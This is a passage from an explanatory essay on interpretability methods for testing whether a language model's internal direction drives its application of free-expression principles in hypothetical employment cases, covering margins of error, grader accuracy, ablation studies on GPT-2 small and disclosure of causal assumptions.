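With 25 pairs, an edit with no average effect could easily appear to shift the outcome by 15 or 20 points. In the invented installation test, 52 of 200 opinions change towards free expression and 4 change away from it, a net shift of 24 points with a margin of error of 6.5. At the same rates, 25 pairs would give a margin of about 18 points. Even if the 70-point contrast were known exactly, installation could be anywhere from 0.08 to 0.61, and the experimenter could not tell whether the contribution was minor or major.

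The contrast also has a margin of error, so she should calculate the fraction's interval by repeatedly resampling whole scenarios and recomputing both the numerator and the denominator. Che and Li do this with matched pairs. Comparing changes across all four cells takes more data because the margin is larger. If the two differences being subtracted vary equally and independently, it is about 1.4 times as large, or 11 points instead of 8 with 200 scenarios.

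Grading errors shrink the measured effects. Che and Li compared their automatic grader with human labels on 574 responses and found a balanced accuracy of 0.94, which is the average of its accuracy on responses that decline to answer and on those that don't. With a grader this accurate, a true contrast of 70 points would measure about 62, because grading errors bring the measured rates in the two cells closer together. Installation would fall from 24 points to 21, and the fraction would stay at 0.34. These figures hold only if the grader makes errors at the same rates on edited and unedited opinions, so lawyers should check samples of both.

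### Repeating the test in new wording

*From Correlation to Cause* (Munigety, 2026) proposes a five-stage method for studying internal features: probe design, feature extraction, causal validation, robustness testing and deployment integration. Probe design includes writing down in advance what would count as success or failure. The legal test covers the first three stages. Its causal validation is stricter than Munigety's SAE test because it swaps matched natural values instead of removing features.

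Munigety tried the method on GPT-2 small, using sentences like the earlier one about Mary and John, and used an SAE to find features that were active when a particular name was the right answer. Removing one of these features lowered the model's preference for its name by 0.67 on average, but with fifteen removed together, the model still answered 98% of prompts correctly. Munigety concludes that the model has redundant pathways. That may be true, but the ten most selective features belonged to ten different names, so many of the fifteen were probably almost inactive on any given prompt. The model's average margin was also large to begin with, and fell only from 3.71 to 3.33. Removing all the features for a single name would be a better test of redundancy.

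Munigety also reports that the most selective features tended to have smaller effects, with a correlation of −0.56. With ten features, a correlation at least that strong would arise by chance about 9% of the time, so this is only suggestive.

The robustness results matter more for legal work. When Munigety reworded the sentences, the features still activated strongly on the right names, but the average effect of removing those features fell from 0.89 to 0.42. So even when a concept can be detected in new wording, editing its representation may not have the same effect there.

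The experimenter should therefore repeat the whole test on 200 scenarios in which employees turn their backs, wear armbands or kneel. Suppose the direction's values still separate the governed cases as well as before and the natural contrast is 60 points, but removing the direction eliminates only 21 of those points, a share of 0.35 instead of the earlier 0.70. The model may depend on this direction mainly when the speech is in words, or it may represent gestures at other tokens.

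The legal test leaves out the deployment stage, which uses features to monitor a working system and compares the harm from missed errors with the harm from false alarms.

### Assumptions to disclose

A causal conclusion also depends on assumptions that the experiment may not test. In *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims*, Lin and Liu (2026) propose that researchers state whether their claim is causal, name the strategy that supports it, list the strategy's assumptions, test at least one of them, and explain how the conclusion would change if those assumptions failed.

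They support the proposal with an audit of ten papers, none of which had a dedicated section on these assumptions. They report the same result for a larger sample of 30, but the coders saw only titles, abstracts and publication details. The coders couldn't tell from these whether a paper had such a section, so the larger audit adds little evidence. Disclosure is still important whatever the count, because readers can't evaluate a causal claim without knowing what it assumes.

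For activation patching, Lin and Liu list three assumptions: the edited components cover all the causal pathways, the patch doesn't activate a dormant pathway, and the outcome measures the property of interest. The four-cell design adds a fourth, that the combination it isolates is the legal principle. For the invented experiment, the disclosure could look like this:

| Assumption | How the experiment tests it | If it fails |
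|---|---|---|
| The edit covers all important pathways | Rescue, and removal at more tokens | The 0.70 for removal may be too low |
| The patch activates no dormant pathway | Copying the whole activation | The 0.34 and the 0.70 may be too high |
| The score measures application | Blind grading by lawyers | The direction may control only wording |
| The combination is the principle | Irrelevant facts, the due-process direction, gestures | The direction may track a phrase or a by-product |

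None of these tests proves its assumption. For example, the direction could activate a dormant pathway even though copying the whole activation has a larger effect.

In their checklist, Joshi and colleagues also ask researchers to specify the quantity they measured, the alternatives they did not rule out, and the models and tasks to which the result applies. They checked 186 claims in 50 papers and judged that about half could be read as stronger than the evidence. That share is uncertain because language models did much of the classification, and under standardised conditions it ranged from 34% to 66% depending on the model used. Common verbs such as "encodes" and "controls" were one reason claims could be read too strongly.

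In the invented results for dismissals over written posts, a government employer made this model 70 points more likely to apply free expression, and replacing the direction's value at the last token of the facts removed 49 of those points. In dismissals over gestures, the same edit removed 21 of 60 points. These results are too limited to support the conclusion that the model uses free expression to decide cases. The experimenter scored only whether the opinion applied the principle, so the direction's effect on who wins is unknown.
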